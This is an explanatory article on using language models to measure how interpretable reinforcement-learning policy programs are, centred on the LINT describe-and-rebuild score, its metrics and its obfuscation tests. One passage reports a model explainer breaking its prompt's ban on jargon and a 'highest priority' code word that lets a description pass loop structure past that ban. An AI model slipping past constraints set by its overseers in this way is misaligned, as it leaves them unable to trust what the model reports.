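# Language models as judges of how interpretable a policy program is

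## Policy programs and the problem of measuring their readability

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, a policy is a function that maps each situation, or state, the agent can meet to an action. Learning means searching for the function that earns the highest expected total reward. Most systems store this function in the weights of a neural network, where people can't read it directly. A policy program expresses the function as code instead, with conditions, loops and named actions. Usually an automated search produces the program by generating candidates, running them on the task and keeping the ones that do well.

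Researchers often call policy programs interpretable but have rarely tested the claim on people. Some now propose having a language model read the programs, and they turn the result into a score. How far can such a score replace a human reader's judgment?

### Two small languages

Searching every possible Python program would be infeasible, so designers restrict the search to a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one task or family of tasks. A grammar defines the language by listing the rules for building a legal program. In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis give a toy example in which every program has the form "if B then C", where B is one of two conditions and C is one of two commands. That language contains exactly four programs, but adding loops and nesting makes the number grow very quickly.

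Two domains recur in this research. Karel the Robot began as a tool for teaching people to program. A robot moves around a grid with walls and can put down or pick up markers. It has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put a marker, pick one up) and five perceptions, which tell it whether the way ahead, left or right is clear and whether its cell holds a marker. In the StairClimber task Karel starts somewhere on a staircase and must reach a marker elsewhere on it. Stepping off the stairs ends the run with a penalty. A search found this program:

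```
1  while noMarkersPresent
2      turnLeft
3      move
4      turnRight
5      move
```

Line 1 checks Karel's cell for a marker, and lines 2 to 5 repeat as long as there is none. Suppose Karel faces right and the stairs rise to the right. Line 2 turns it to face up, line 3 moves it up one cell, line 4 turns it back to face right, and line 5 moves it right one cell, so each pass climbs one step. When Karel lands on the marker, the condition in line 1 fails and the program stops.

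MicroRTS is a simplified strategy game for two players. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, a Base trains Workers, and a Barracks trains three kinds of combat unit (Light, Ranged and Heavy). A Karel program runs once from start to finish, but the game runs a MicroRTS program again from the start at every time step to assign each unit an action. A command has no effect on a unit that cannot carry it out. Once a unit has an action, later lines cannot change it, so earlier lines take priority. Bashir and colleagues use the following program to illustrate the language.

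| Line | Reading |
|---|---|
| `for(Unit u):` | Go through the player's units one at a time and try the four commands below on each. |
| `u.train(Ranged, Right, 4)` | If the unit is a Barracks, train a Ranged unit on the cell to its right, unless the player already has four. |
| `u.harvest(9)` | If the unit is a Worker, send it to collect resources, unless nine Workers are already doing so. |
| `u.attack(Closest)` | If the unit can fight and still has no action, send it at the nearest enemy. |
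| `u.train(Worker, Up, 1)` | If the unit is a Base, train a Worker on the cell above, unless the player already has one. |

Each line of this program is easy to understand, but the whole is harder, and a reader could follow every line and still wrongly expect the program to produce an army. No line builds a Barracks, so the command to train Ranged units does nothing unless the player already owns one. The last line stops at one Worker, so the limit of nine harvesters matters only if the player starts with more than nine. If the player starts with one Base and one Worker, the Worker will harvest for as long as there is anything to harvest, leaving no unit to attack.

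### Why researchers call these programs interpretable

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali et al., 2018) made an early and influential case for policy programs. Neural networks are hard to interpret and check, which is a drawback wherever safety matters. The paper argued that people could read a program written in a well-chosen language, and that existing software could verify its properties. It also argued that restricting the language would steer the search towards policies that generalize to new situations.

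Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in a car-racing simulator, then searched for a program that imitated it. The program was slower, averaging 61.56 seconds a lap on one track against the network's 54.27. But on four tracks that neither had trained on, the networks crashed every time and the programs finished. They also proved limits on how abruptly the program could change its acceleration. They did not measure readability. Interpretability, they wrote, "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and they instead gave the example of a printed program that controls the accelerator.

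That program uses two of the 29 available sensors. When the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program pushes the engine-speed reading towards 0.44, and everywhere else towards 0.40. It does this by PID control, a standard engineering method that adds up the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change, here multiplied by 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 respectively. An engineer who knows PID control can work this out from the text, but most other people will see a formula full of constants. Printing the program therefore does not show whether its reader can understand it.

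Recent papers still rely on intuition or a displayed program to argue that policy programs are interpretable. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes several kinds of policy program as "intuitively" more interpretable than neural ones. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) display a one-line program that balances a pole on a moving cart, and leave evaluation with people to future work. They do warn that users may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable, even though nobody has validated its behaviour. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) also bases its argument on a displayed rule and leaves human studies to future work.

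*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) asked three people with programming experience to repair Karel programs that performed poorly. With up to three edits per program they raised the reward by 97% on average, and with up to five by 125%. This is evidence that people can work with the code, but the sample was small, and the participants' screen displayed the robot's movements and the new reward after an edit, so some of the gain may have come from trial and error. One of the programs they received contained more than two dozen right turns in a row, nearly all of them redundant because four right turns leave the robot facing its original direction.

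Writing a policy as a program does not guarantee that it is interpretable. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) illustrates this with a domain-specific language whose commands add layers and nodes to a neural network. Every neural network is then a program in that language, but is no easier to understand than before.

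Many policy programs, including the racing and pole-balancing ones, choose between branches by testing a weighted sum of sensor readings. Bashir and colleagues note in their later paper that such programs are equivalent to a common type of neural network, so anyone who calls all of them interpretable would have to say the same of the networks. They allow that an expert might be able to interpret a small one, which suggests that interpretability depends on both size and the reader. An easy-to-read language doesn't guarantee an interpretable program either, since the StairClimber program and the one with two dozen right turns are both written in Karel's language.

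### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the word covers at least three different quantities.

Perceived interpretability is how interpretable people say a program is, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers can easily collect these ratings by asking people directly, but people can be wrong about what they have understood.

Measured comprehension is how often people correctly answer a question that tests their understanding of the program. Bashir and colleagues had participants read a policy program and then pick the video that matched its behaviour from several options. The weak point of this measure is the question, because if some of the videos are obviously wrong, a participant can find the right one by elimination without understanding much of the program.

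Simulatability is how well a reader can predict what a program will do from its text alone. The idea goes back at least to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which discusses whether a person could take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The essay adds that this could refer to the time needed to read the whole model or the time needed to run it on one input. These differ for a large decision tree, which is long to read in full but quick to run because each decision follows only one path through it.

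A program can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone might well give the MicroRTS program above a high rating and then pick the wrong video. The pole-balancing program multiplies four readings by four constants, adds another constant and pushes the cart left if the total is above zero, otherwise right. Anyone with a calculator can predict its next action but may still have no idea how the cart will move over the next ten seconds. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested explanations of models that work on text and tables, and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how well it helped them anticipate the model's output. The study did not cover policy programs, but its finding probably applies to code too.

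Testing more people is the obvious remedy, but it takes unusual effort for policy programs. Before reading the first program, a participant has to learn the domain and a language that hardly anyone outside the field has used. Even a study with only three volunteers, by Trivedi and colleagues, gave each of them an hour and a half for three programs. Bashir and colleagues put their participants through a tutorial on the domain and the language, followed by review questions, and added a worked example for MicroRTS because its language is so unlike ordinary ones. They recruited 93 people and covered nine programs, five for Karel and four for MicroRTS. Two of the MicroRTS programs were deliberately cluttered versions of the other two. A single run of a search for MicroRTS policies produced about a thousand programs.

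### Scores from a language model

A language model can process a description of a new DSL in seconds and then read a thousand programs written in it. Researchers have used language models to measure program readability in three ways.

The simplest method is to give the reader model the program and ask it for a rating. Bashir and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline. Their prompt explains the domain and its language, lists several programs and requests a score between 0 and 1 for each. It asks the model to consider the clarity of the logic, the simplicity of the structure and how clearly one can understand the program's behaviour. They averaged the scores over repeated runs because the same prompt can produce different numbers. The result resembles perceived interpretability and has the same drawback, since the procedure doesn't check whether the reader has understood the program.

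Another approach, the LINT score (for LLM-based INTerpretability), tests whether a policy can be rebuilt from a plain-language description. One language model describes the policy, another rebuilds the program from that description alone, and the score measures how closely the rebuilt policy behaves like the original. The assumption is that if a policy can be rebuilt accurately this way, a person could probably understand it too.

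In a simulation test, the reader model predicts what the program will output in a particular case, and a computer grades the prediction by running the program. This measures simulatability, with a language model in place of the human. Researchers already use the same method to judge explanations of other models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps a simulator predict a model's outputs. A policy program needs no separate explanation because the reader model works from the code.

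Readability can also be measured without a reader. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) train small policies to imitate large neural networks, rewrite them all as plain step-by-step Python, and measure how long each takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. These measurements are easy and repeatable, but they would not change if someone replaced every meaningful name in a program with a meaningless one of the same length, which might confuse a human or machine reader.

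### Comparing a model's ranking with a person's

To check whether any of these scores tracks human judgement, researchers mostly use a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho. This is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the same items. For example, it can compare how a person and a reader model each rank four programs from most to least interpretable.

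| Program | Person's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With n items and no ties, rho is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here S is 2 and n is 4, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If the model had swapped A and D instead of B and C, S would be 18 and rho would be −0.8, because swapping the best and worst programs adds far more to S than swapping two neighbours. A complete reversal gives −1, and a ranking unrelated to the person's gives about 0 on average.

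Rho depends only on the order of the scores. If the person scores the four programs 5, 4, 2 and 1 and the model gives them 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, rho is 1, even though the model's scores barely differ. Rho is also unreliable in small samples. Four programs can be ranked in 24 ways, four of which give a rho of 0.8 or more, so a model ranking at random would do at least as well as the one in the table one time in six.

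## Scoring a policy by describing it and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues proposed the LINT score in 2023 and changed several details in their later preprint, which added the user studies.

### The procedure

Scoring one program takes four steps.

1. The explainer receives the program, an account of its DSL (the grammar plus notes on what each command does) and a set of constraints. It writes a description of the policy in ordinary language.
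2. The verifier reads the description and answers yes or no: does it use programming jargon or give step-by-step instructions for rebuilding the code? If the answer is yes, the explainer writes another description.
3. The reconstructor receives the approved description and the same account of the DSL, but not the program. It writes a new program.
4. A computer runs both programs and measures how similarly they behave.

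Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for all three roles and changed only the prompt. Write π for the original program, G for the DSL and C for the constraints. The explainer's description is then E(π, G, C), and the reconstructor turns it into the program R(E(π, G, C), G), or π′ for short. If B measures how alike two programs behave, the score for a set of n programs is

LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, R(E(π, G, C), G)),

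where the sum runs over the programs in the set. So the score is the average similarity between each program and its rebuilt version. With n = 1 it is the score of a single program.

The last step does not rely on a model's judgment, which is an advantage over direct rating. But the score depends heavily on the choice of B.

### Measuring whether two policies behave alike

The main choice for B is action agreement, the fraction of test states in which the two policies choose the same action. For a set S of test states, it equals (1/|S|) Σ 1[π(s) = π′(s)], where 1[·] is 1 when the actions are the same and 0 otherwise. In MicroRTS, the states come from games between the original program and ten opponents.

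Here is an invented example with a single Worker and eight states.

| States | Original program | Rebuilt program | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | harvest | harvest | 6 |
| 7 | build a Barracks | harvest | 0 |
| 8 | attack the nearest enemy | harvest | 0 |

Action agreement is 6/8, or 0.75, even though the rebuilt program never builds or fights. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that two quite different strategies can agree on most actions because workers spend so much of a match collecting resources. When they compared each program with a randomly chosen one from the same search, the two agreed in 73% of states, so a score of 0.73 on this measure is poor.

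Agreement also depends on which states are compared. In the example they all come from the original program's match. If the rebuilt program played its own match, it would keep reaching positions where the original would have built a Barracks long ago, and agreement might fall to, say, 0.5. *LINT* (Bashir, 2024), a master's thesis on the method, describes computing agreement on both sets of states and averaging the two, which here would give 0.625.

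The 2023 paper adds two measures. The outcome metric is the fraction of opponents against which both programs get the same result (win, draw or loss). It is not very informative if the opponents are so weak or so strong that nearly every program gets the same results. The feature metric counts how many units of each of six types a player produces in a match and how many resources it collects, then averages the normalized differences between the two programs. A score of zero means the counts are identical, but the counts don't include what the units did.

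The later preprint drops both and uses action agreement alongside a return metric, the average absolute difference between the rewards the two programs earn from the same starting states. Zero is again the best score. In Karel's StairClimber task, reaching the marker earns 1 and stepping off the stairs earns −1, so an original that succeeds and a rebuilt version that falls off differ by 2. Two programs that wander without reaching the marker or stepping off the stairs both earn 0, so the metric scores them as identical.

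### A worked example from MicroRTS

Bashir and colleagues print one MicroRTS program next to the version that the reconstructor produced. Indentation is left out here.

| Line | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `for(Unit u)` | `for(Unit u)` |
| 2 | `for(Unit u)` | `u.train(Worker, Up, 2)` |
| 3 | `u.train(Worker, Up, 2)` | `u.attack_if_in_range()` |
| 4 | `u.attack_if_in_range()` | `for(Unit u)` |
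| 5 | `u.train(Heavy, EnemyDir, 8)` | `u.train(Heavy, EnemyDir, 8)` |
| 6 | `for(Unit u)` | `for(Unit u)` |
| 7 | `u.train(Light, Left, 100)` | `u.train(Light, Left, 100)` |
| 8 | `u.build(Barracks, EnemyDir, 1)` | `u.build(Barracks, EnemyDir, 1)` |
| 9 | `u.harvest(25)` | `u.harvest(25)` |
| 10 | `u.attack(Closest)` | `u.attack(Closest)` |

The explainer's three-paragraph description presents a two-part strategy. In the first, every unit tries to train two Workers, stands guard if it can't, and trains up to eight Heavy units. In the second, the units produce up to "a whopping 100" Light units, build a Barracks towards the enemy, send up to 25 units to harvest, and attack the closest enemy.

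The reconstructor recovered every command and number, but it moved a loop. In the original program, the Worker training command is inside a nested loop. When the outer loop reaches its first unit, the inner loop tries the command on all the player's units, including the Base, so Worker training gets first use of the player's resources. In the rebuilt program, the command isn't tried on the Base until the outer loop reaches it, and by then other commands could have used up all the resources.

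Bashir and colleagues report that, in practice, the two programs behave identically on their measures. The player trains Workers at the very start of a match, when it has no Barracks for training Heavy or Light units and too few resources to build one, so nothing competes with Worker training for resources. The programs might still behave differently in some matches. If a Worker died late in the game, the rebuilt program could spend its resources on soldiers before replacing it.

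Both programs in this example place new Workers above the Base, Heavy units towards the enemy and Light units to the left, but the description gives none of these directions. The DSL offers five options each time, so a reconstructor choosing evenly at random would match all three once in 125 attempts on average. GPT-4 is probably more likely to produce some directions than others, and it had five attempts, but Bashir and colleagues don't explain the match. At least some of what a rebuilt program gets right may therefore not come from the description.

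They did check how well the reconstructor could do with no description. They told GPT-4 about the map, asked for five programs that would play well, and kept the one closest to the original. Bashir reports that these programs agreed with the originals in 34% of states, against about 94% for programs rebuilt from descriptions. Descriptions clearly carry most of the information. Still, the prompt asked GPT-4 for programs that play well, not for guesses at what this particular search would have produced, and even a random program from the search agrees with the original in far more than 34% of states.

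### Why the constraints carry the argument

Successful rebuilding is weak evidence by itself that a program is interpretable, because one model can pass any program to another by copying out its code. Bashir and colleagues again use the example of a neural network written as a program. The explainer could list the layers and every weight, the reconstructor could type them back in, and the program would get a perfect score even though nobody understands it. LINT needs the constraints to distinguish explanations from copies of this kind.

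The constraints require ordinary language and forbid programming jargon and line-by-line instructions. The later preprint includes the full prompts, which are stricter in places. The explainer may use numbers but not the word "nested", and for Karel it may not say that the robot enters a cycle, because that hints at a loop.

The MicroRTS prompts also contain a way around the ban. The explainer must describe a command in a nested loop as having the highest priority, and the reconstructor must put the highest-priority commands in the innermost loops, so "highest priority" becomes a code word for a nested loop. A person who read only the description would not have the reconstructor's instruction for turning priority back into loops, though the wording is defensible because nesting means priority to someone playing the game. The explainer must also write a description from which another language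 model can rewrite the program, so it isn't writing only for people.

It is debatable whether the published description describes the program's behaviour or paraphrases its code line by line. It contains no jargon, but it goes through the program's seven commands in the same order as the code and gives the limits on each. According to the description, every unit is asked to train Workers. This matches the loop in the code, but in the game only a Base can train them.

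### Can one model police another?

The verifier is needed because the explainer sometimes breaks the rules, for example by writing "after a nested for-loop". Bashir raises the objection that if GPT-4 can't be relied on to follow instructions as an explainer, it may not be reliable as a verifier either, and proposes a verifier for the verifier, with further layers if necessary. The later preprint suggests calling the verifier several times and taking a vote. In the experiments, the verifier ran only once per description, and Bashir and colleagues report that every description it approved satisfied the constraints.

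Voting helps only if the errors are independent. Suppose a verifier misses one violation in five. If three calls err independently, a majority vote misses the violation about 10% of the time. If all three always miss the same violations, the rate stays at 20%. Copies of one model reading the same text probably miss many of the same violations.

A more basic limit is that the verifier, according to the printed prompt, receives the DSL and the description but not the program. It can detect jargon, but it can't check whether a fluent description follows the code line by line or whether the description is true.

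*Scheduling That Speaks* suggests a rule-based check for descriptions of its scheduling programs. A description may mention only concepts that appear in the program, and must state correctly whether each one counts for or against a choice. Ordinary software could run this check and catch some false descriptions without another model, but it would not catch dictation.

### The best of five or the average of five

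As with direct rating, a single run isn't enough. In 2023 Bashir and colleagues had the reconstructor write k = 5 programs from one description of each program and kept the best score. In the later preprint they computed the score five times and reported the average.

The difference can be large. If the five trials score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, the older rule gives 0.95 and the newer one 0.55. In Karel's Maze task, where the robot has to find a marker, the reconstructor reproduced the policy's behaviour perfectly in one run, with an action agreement of 1.0, but the average over five runs was 0.626.

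Keeping the best score prevents a slip in one attempt, such as a misplaced bracket, from counting against the original program. But it can also give a high score to a program that models usually fail to rebuild. Suppose each attempt either succeeds completely or scores zero. A program that the reconstructor gets right 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, while a program it gets right 60% of the time has a 99% chance. Averaging separates the two programs more clearly, with expected scores of 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0.83 and 0.99.

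The two rules can rank the same programs in opposite orders. If one program scores 0.95 in one trial and 0.2 in the other four, it beats a program that scores 0.7 in all five under the older rule. Under the newer rule it loses, with an average of 0.35 against 0.7. Averaging seems better for comparing programs, since a policy that takes a reader five attempts to understand is not easy to understand.

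Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable. The unaltered MicroRTS programs averaged about 0.94 for action agreement in the 2023 paper and 0.72 in the later preprint. The change of rule probably explains much of the drop, although Bashir and colleagues also selected the programs differently.

### Grading the code or grading the model

A program may score 0.3 because it is obscure, because it is clear but the explainer misread it, or because the reconstructor failed to turn a good description into legal code. LINT produces one number for the whole chain, so the score does not distinguish these cases.

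Failures of the last kind were a concern. The reconstructor's prompt for Karel has 13 guidelines, and several deal with spaces and brackets. For example, the reconstructor must write `c( h c)`, not `c(h c)`. A misplaced space could ruin a rebuilt program even if the original was easy to read.

Bugs can also lower a readable program's score. Bashir considers a clearly written sorting program with a bug that makes it fail every test. A person might call it very readable, but it would score zero in the thesis's tests on ordinary C programs, which compare outputs with the correct answers. LINT for policies avoids this problem by comparing the rebuilt program with the original, but a buggy policy will still get a low score if the explainer describes what it was meant to do instead of what it does.

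The strongest reason to worry about the reader is that Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, use almost the same loop to grade the model rather than the program. They have a model describe a piece of code, have the same model rewrite the code from its description, and run tests to see whether the new version works. For each piece of code, they collect three descriptions and one rewrite from each, then average the results.

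They tried this on seven models with HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They compared the results with each model's ordinary score, which is the share of problems it solves at the first attempt from a human-written description. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.96, and the rank correlation was 0.90. On ARCADE, a set of data-science problems, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.81.

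All seven models worked from the same HumanEval solutions, yet their round-trip scores ranged from 8.3% for the weakest model to 40.2% for the strongest. This variation is useful for grading models but a problem for LINT, because the scores differed even though the code was equally readable throughout. A LINT score therefore means little unless the model used is named, and scores from GPT-4 can't be compared with scores from a newer model.

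The same paper also has evidence in LINT's favour. Allamanis and colleagues took 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source Python projects and found that one model's score varied widely between projects, which suggests that the code does affect the score. Scores from two Google models of different strength, Gemini Pro and Gemini Nano 2, also ranked the projects in a similar order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But readability may not be the cause. One of the projects with very good scores was a collection of textbook algorithms, which probably appeared many times in both models' training data.

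Two features of their design would be useful for LINT. They limit each description to 128 characters, a rule that a computer can enforce by counting and that leaves no room to dictate a network's weights. A policy program might need a longer limit, but the principle carries over. They also measure what the description contributes, a quantity they call the forward lift:

lift = score with the model's description − score with an uninformative one.

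The uninformative description is "TODO: Implement." On HumanEval, the strongest model had a lift of 30.4 percentage points, while the weakest had −0.2, so its descriptions did not help. Applying the same subtraction to LINT would remove whatever the reconstructor can guess without the description, such as those three unstated directions.

Using one model in both roles avoids mismatches between a describer and a rewriter, but that model must then be good at both tasks, and a model can be much better at one than the other. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tested this without descriptions. The researchers gave 15 open models the code of four compression algorithms and had them work out, without running it, how the code would compress a text and how it would restore the original. Answers had to match exactly, apart from a small tolerance for decimals.

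With arithmetic coding, the model QwQ-32B found the compressed form for 27.6% of inputs within five tries but recovered the original text for only 2.3%. With Huffman coding, all 15 models failed every time at compression, while QwQ-32B recovered the original text 7.9% of the time. The evidence for LINT is indirect, because tracing an algorithm by hand differs from describing a strategy, and the models had at most about 33 billion parameters. But it shows that competence in one direction does not guarantee competence in the other, so a low round-trip score could come from either the description or the rebuilding.

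A researcher could test whether a low score comes from the description or the rebuilding by substituting a description written by an expert. Suppose a program scores 0.3 with the explainer's description. If the reconstructor reaches 0.9 with the expert's, the problem was the explainer's description; if it reaches only 0.35, the problem is probably in the rebuilding. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) makes a similar separation for competitive programming by comparing model-written solution outlines with reference ones. However, assessing the outlines required an elite programmer, and such work can take several hours. A less laborious option, which Bashir suggests for future research, is to use different models as explainer and reconstructor and see which change affects the score.

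To learn about the program, one has to hold the models, prompts, language and test states fixed and change only the code. Even then, two policies can differ in how complicated their behaviour is as well as in how readable they are. The cleanest comparison is between two programs that do the same thing in every state, one written plainly and the other cluttered. Any consistent gap between their scores must come from the text, although it may reflect what confuses GPT-4 rather than people.

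## Tests with deliberately obfuscated programs

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is harder to read. Bashir and colleagues used obfuscation to test LINT without recruiting human readers. A valid interpretability score should fall when someone obfuscates a program, and fall further as the obfuscation gets heavier. They ran the first tests in 2023 with GPT-4.

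### Ten C programs

Bashir and colleagues collected two C programs for each of ten small tasks, including sorting letters, computing factorials and playing tic-tac-toe. One program was plainly written, and the other was a winning entry in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC), whose entrants try to write working programs that nobody can follow. Each program's score was the fraction of inputs for which the rebuilt program gave the right output. All ten plain programs scored 1.0, and all ten contest entries scored 0.0.

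GPT-4's description of one contest entry was partly right. The program prints every subset of a list except the full list, and keeps track of the current subset by flipping one bit in the first character of each item. GPT-4 described items as switching between "normal" and "greater than normal", which is fairly close to the mechanism. But the description never mentions subsets, and the reconstructor could not produce a working program from it.

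The result is as clear as it could be, but the two programs in a pair differ in more than readability. The plain sorting program contains a function called `sortStringAlphabetically`, so a reader can describe it without looking at the logic, while the contest entry for subsets has variables named Q and O. In some pairs, the programs also use different methods. To estimate π, the plain program scatters random points over a square and counts how many land inside a circle, while the contest entry measures a circle drawn in its own source code with underscores and hyphens.

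Program length, at least, can't explain the result. In the three pairs that Bashir and colleagues print in their later preprint, the contest entries have 9, 6 and 4 lines, while the plain programs have 18, 11 and 16. A score that only penalized length would therefore get all three pairs wrong.

### Useless code in policy programs

The obfuscation used for policies was milder and consisted of adding code that has no effect. One MicroRTS snippet loops over the player's units and orders every unit that is not a Worker to harvest, which does nothing because only Workers can harvest. Two cluttered versions were made of each of 20 policies from a single search, one with 10 extra lines and one with 23.

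The table compares the rebuilt programs with two baselines that pick another policy at random instead of rebuilding the program. Lower is better in the last column.

| Program compared with the original | Action agreement | Same match result | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt, no useless code | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.133 |
| Rebuilt, 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.272 |
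| Rebuilt, 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.418 |
| Random policy from the same search | 0.733 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Random policy from a search on another map | 0.564 | 0.470 | 0.486 |

All three measures get worse at each step by more than the margin of error, as Bashir and colleagues predicted. They saw the same trend in ten policies that people had written in Java, where action agreement fell from 0.98 to 0.92 with 38 useless lines and to 0.85 with 71.

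For policies with 23 useless lines, action agreement was no better than for a random policy from the same search. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1, the three versions score about 0.79, 0.50 and 0 for action agreement. The heavily cluttered policies also did no better than the random policy on units and resources, and did worse on match results. These results are from the best of five attempts. The Java policies have no random-policy baseline, so it is hard to know whether 0.85 is good or bad.

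"No better than chance" should be interpreted carefully here, because policies from one search resemble each other and the reconstructor had never seen any of them. Even the heavily cluttered policies scored far above the 34% that GPT-4 reached without a description, so their descriptions still contained a lot of information. But most of it may have concerned routine actions such as harvesting. On match results, programs written without a description scored 0.420, which differs from 0.490 by less than the margin of error.

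### The later figures

In the preprint, Bashir and colleagues repeated the test on a new sample of MicroRTS policies and added five Karel programs, one per task. Lower scores are better on the return metric.

| Domain and measure | Unaltered | Light obfuscation | Heavy obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS, action agreement | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| MicroRTS, return metric | 0.880 | 0.951 | 1.031 |
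| Karel, action agreement | 0.327 | 0.182 | 0.088 |
| Karel, return metric | 0.750 | 1.026 | 1.071 |

The results point in the same direction as those from 2023, but the numbers aren't comparable. The preprint averages its five attempts, adds 35 lines instead of 23 for heavy obfuscation in MicroRTS, and has no random-policy baseline. If two random policies agreed about as often in this sample as in 2023, even the unaltered programs, at 0.721, were no closer to their originals than a random policy.

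The Karel result rests on very few programs. In the preprint's user study, which used the same five unaltered programs, three scored below 0.05. Their scores could hardly drop further, so nearly all of the fall from 0.327 to 0.088 must come from the other two, StairClimber and Maze. Running each program several times reduces the margin of error but doesn't add any programs.

### What else could lower the score

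Length could also explain the policy results. The two MicroRTS policies in the user study went from 11 lines to 23 when Bashir and colleagues obfuscated them. A longer program gives the explainer more to describe and the reconstructor more chances to make mistakes, even if every line is clear. The C programs don't settle this because they differ in so many other ways. A better control would compare the cluttered policy with an equally long one in which every line does something. That would reintroduce differences in behaviour, so it might be better still to write the same policy in two ways that take the same number of lines.

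Useless code can also mislead the reconstructor. Another of the snippets orders Workers to train up to 16 Ranged units, which Workers can't do. If the explainer mentions the Ranged units but not that the order is impossible, the reconstructor may write a command that a Barracks can carry out, and the rebuilt policy will train an army that the original never had. Noticing impossible commands is only a small part of understanding a program. The test doesn't cover the constants and weighted sums that make many policy programs hard to read.

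Some of the "useless" code may affect the policy's behaviour. One of the heavier MicroRTS snippets in the preprint includes a command to train up to nine Heavy units, with no condition to prevent a Barracks from executing it. If the player owns a Barracks, this command could change what the policy does, and the versions would then differ in behaviour as well as in text.

More importantly, the test only covers large differences. When two programs come from the same search, it is rare for half of one to be junk. LINT is also less reliable for single programs than the averages suggest. In the user study's MicroRTS policies, obfuscation lowered one score from 0.835 to 0.695, but the other only from 0.754 to 0.712, which is within the margin of error over ten runs. So LINT could not reliably detect that the second policy had doubled in length with code that does nothing.

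Direct rating did worse. When Bashir and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the same policies between 0 and 1, it rated both higher after obfuscation, although people rated the obfuscated versions lower. Its ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.64 for one policy and from 0.68 to 0.75 for the other. Direct rating therefore failed the test on both policies, although two is a small sample.

### Ratings after changes to names and comments

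Direct ratings do respond to other kinds of damage. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, to rate the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. Each model rated each class ten times in four versions: the original, one without comments, one with meaningful names replaced by the names of vegetables and spices, and one with fixes for the style problems flagged by a standard checking tool. They call this a quasi-experiment because they did not assign the changes at random.

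Removing comments had a modest effect. Of the 108 combinations of model and class, the average score fell in 38 and rose in nine. Fixing style problems had no consistent effect, with 16 scores rising and 14 falling. Using vegetable names lowered almost every score, and the models' written reasons mentioned bad names 890 times, compared with four times for the original code.

The effect of obfuscating names varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell by about 54% on average and GPT-4o's by about 12%, with three classes unchanged. Scores from an older readability classifier, which Simões and Venson used as their reference, hardly changed. All of these scores moved in roughly the expected direction, so an obfuscation test alone can't show which are closest to a person's. Simões and Venson had no human ratings of the altered classes and leave that comparison to future work.

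A model gave the same class different scores across its ten attempts in 9.37% to 14.58% of combinations, depending on the version, and most often with the confusing names. Gemini 2.0 Pro accounted for 18 of the 47 cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash for none. Most ratings were therefore repeatable, though repeatable ratings can still be bad.

### Would the contest programs still score zero?

GPT-4's failure on the contest entries was typical of models at the time. *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (2023) gave two GPT models 100 winning entries from the same contest and asked for readable versions. Both failed to produce code that compiled and ran.

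Later models got much better at this. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) reports that standard models often make only local edits to heavily scrambled code or write something that won't compile, while reasoning models such as GPT-5, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can restore the original structure. The software company Elastic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 on a program scrambled with Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool, and concluded that language models can defeat various levels of obfuscation, though heavy obfuscation greatly raises the time and cost. In an anecdotal but directly relevant report on the forum Hacker News, a contest entrant wrote that models were "pretty good" at deobfuscating many entries, including the entrant's own.

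Ten zeros out of ten would therefore be surprising today, but a high score would be hard to interpret because the contest publishes its winners. The page for the 2025 contest, IOCCC's *Twenty Ninth International Obfuscated C Code Contest*, links to all the winning programs and recommends their authors' remarks for more detail. A new model may have been trained on an explanation of an older entry, and could recognize the program instead of working out what it does. Anyone repeating the test should write new obfuscated programs.

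Recognition may also have helped with the plain programs. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the meaningful names in ordinary Python classes and asked models to summarize the classes. Another model graded the summaries out of 100. GPT-4o's average fell from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper game from the original code, but without the names it described grid updates line by line. On solutions to programming-contest problems, which mostly have short, uninformative names to begin with, GPT-4o's average fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

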